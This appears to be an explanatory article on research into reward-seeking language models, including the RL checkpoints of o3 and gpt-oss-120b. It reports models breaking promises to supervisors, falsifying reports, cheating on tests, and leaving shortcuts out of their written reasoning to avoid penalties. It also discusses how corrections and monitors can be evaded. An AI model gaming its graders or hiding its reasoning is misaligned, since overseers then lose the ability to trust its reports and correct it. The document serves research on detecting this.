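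Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user leaned slightly toward the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

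They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training continued, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. This makes it less likely that the grader's gap grew simply because later checkpoints learned more from the documents. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on some of the others.

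Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when it supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty made the larger difference. In one example, the model recalled that the leadership opposed breaking commitments, reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its promise, and broke the promise. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second task, where the model could falsify reports.

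Training a model to cheat on tests strengthened the effect. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

These results are good evidence that some models act on what they believe the grader rewards, and that reinforcement learning can increase this tendency. They do not show why a model does so, which might be because it values a high score for its own sake or because a high score protects some other aim. The documents also described what the grader rewarded, so the experiment did not test whether a model would search for unknown flaws in a learned evaluator, as the actor in Turner's argument does.

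Not every reinforcement learning run has this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. It differs from o3 in many ways, so this result doesn't identify what made o3 more responsive to its grader.

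### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The variety of tasks may affect which exploits a model learns. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates. With ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has about 1,000 updates in which to develop. With 1,000 kinds, it has about ten. Working out what the grader rewards can earn a high score on every kind of task, so every update could strengthen that strategy.

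*Physics of RL* describes a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start, provided the training was varied enough. The boundary between where it dominated and where it didn't was roughly a straight line when the starting probability and the variety were both plotted on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold reduction in the starting probability therefore multiplied the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

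In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that carry over between tasks, such as reward-seeking. They tested the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models.

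Training on varied tasks also favours general strategies other than reward-seeking. Arithmetic is useful in many tasks, and so is a disposition to do what the user intends. If the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, training does not favour reward-seeking over that disposition. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where the grader makes mistakes, because a model that anticipates those mistakes scores higher. Adding more kinds of task with equally flawed graders could therefore make the problem worse. Varied data is still useful for fitting the evaluator, because it usually makes the evaluator's scores more accurate.

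The toy model and the framework's prediction don't show how much task variety contributed to the change in o3. Testing that would require training otherwise similar models on different numbers of tasks and measuring reward-seeking in each.

### Correcting a model that aims at its grader

Refreshing the evaluator counters drift because it lowers the scores of overrated outputs. But the same correction might teach a reward-seeking model only that this grader now checks for the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study that gives preliminary support for this concern, in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

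Held-out evaluators have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test can try to satisfy whoever set it, even if the test isn't used in training. When Højmark and colleagues put the grader's and the users' conflicting preferences in the prompt, one model chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. This was one reason the researchers taught the preferences through documents instead.

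Developers can look for such reasoning in what a model writes before it answers, but training can also affect what the model writes. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, and that the model then left more of its shortcuts unmentioned. A model can also take its grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. If developers added this kind of monitor's output to the reward, the monitor would become another learned evaluator, and training could exploit its errors too.
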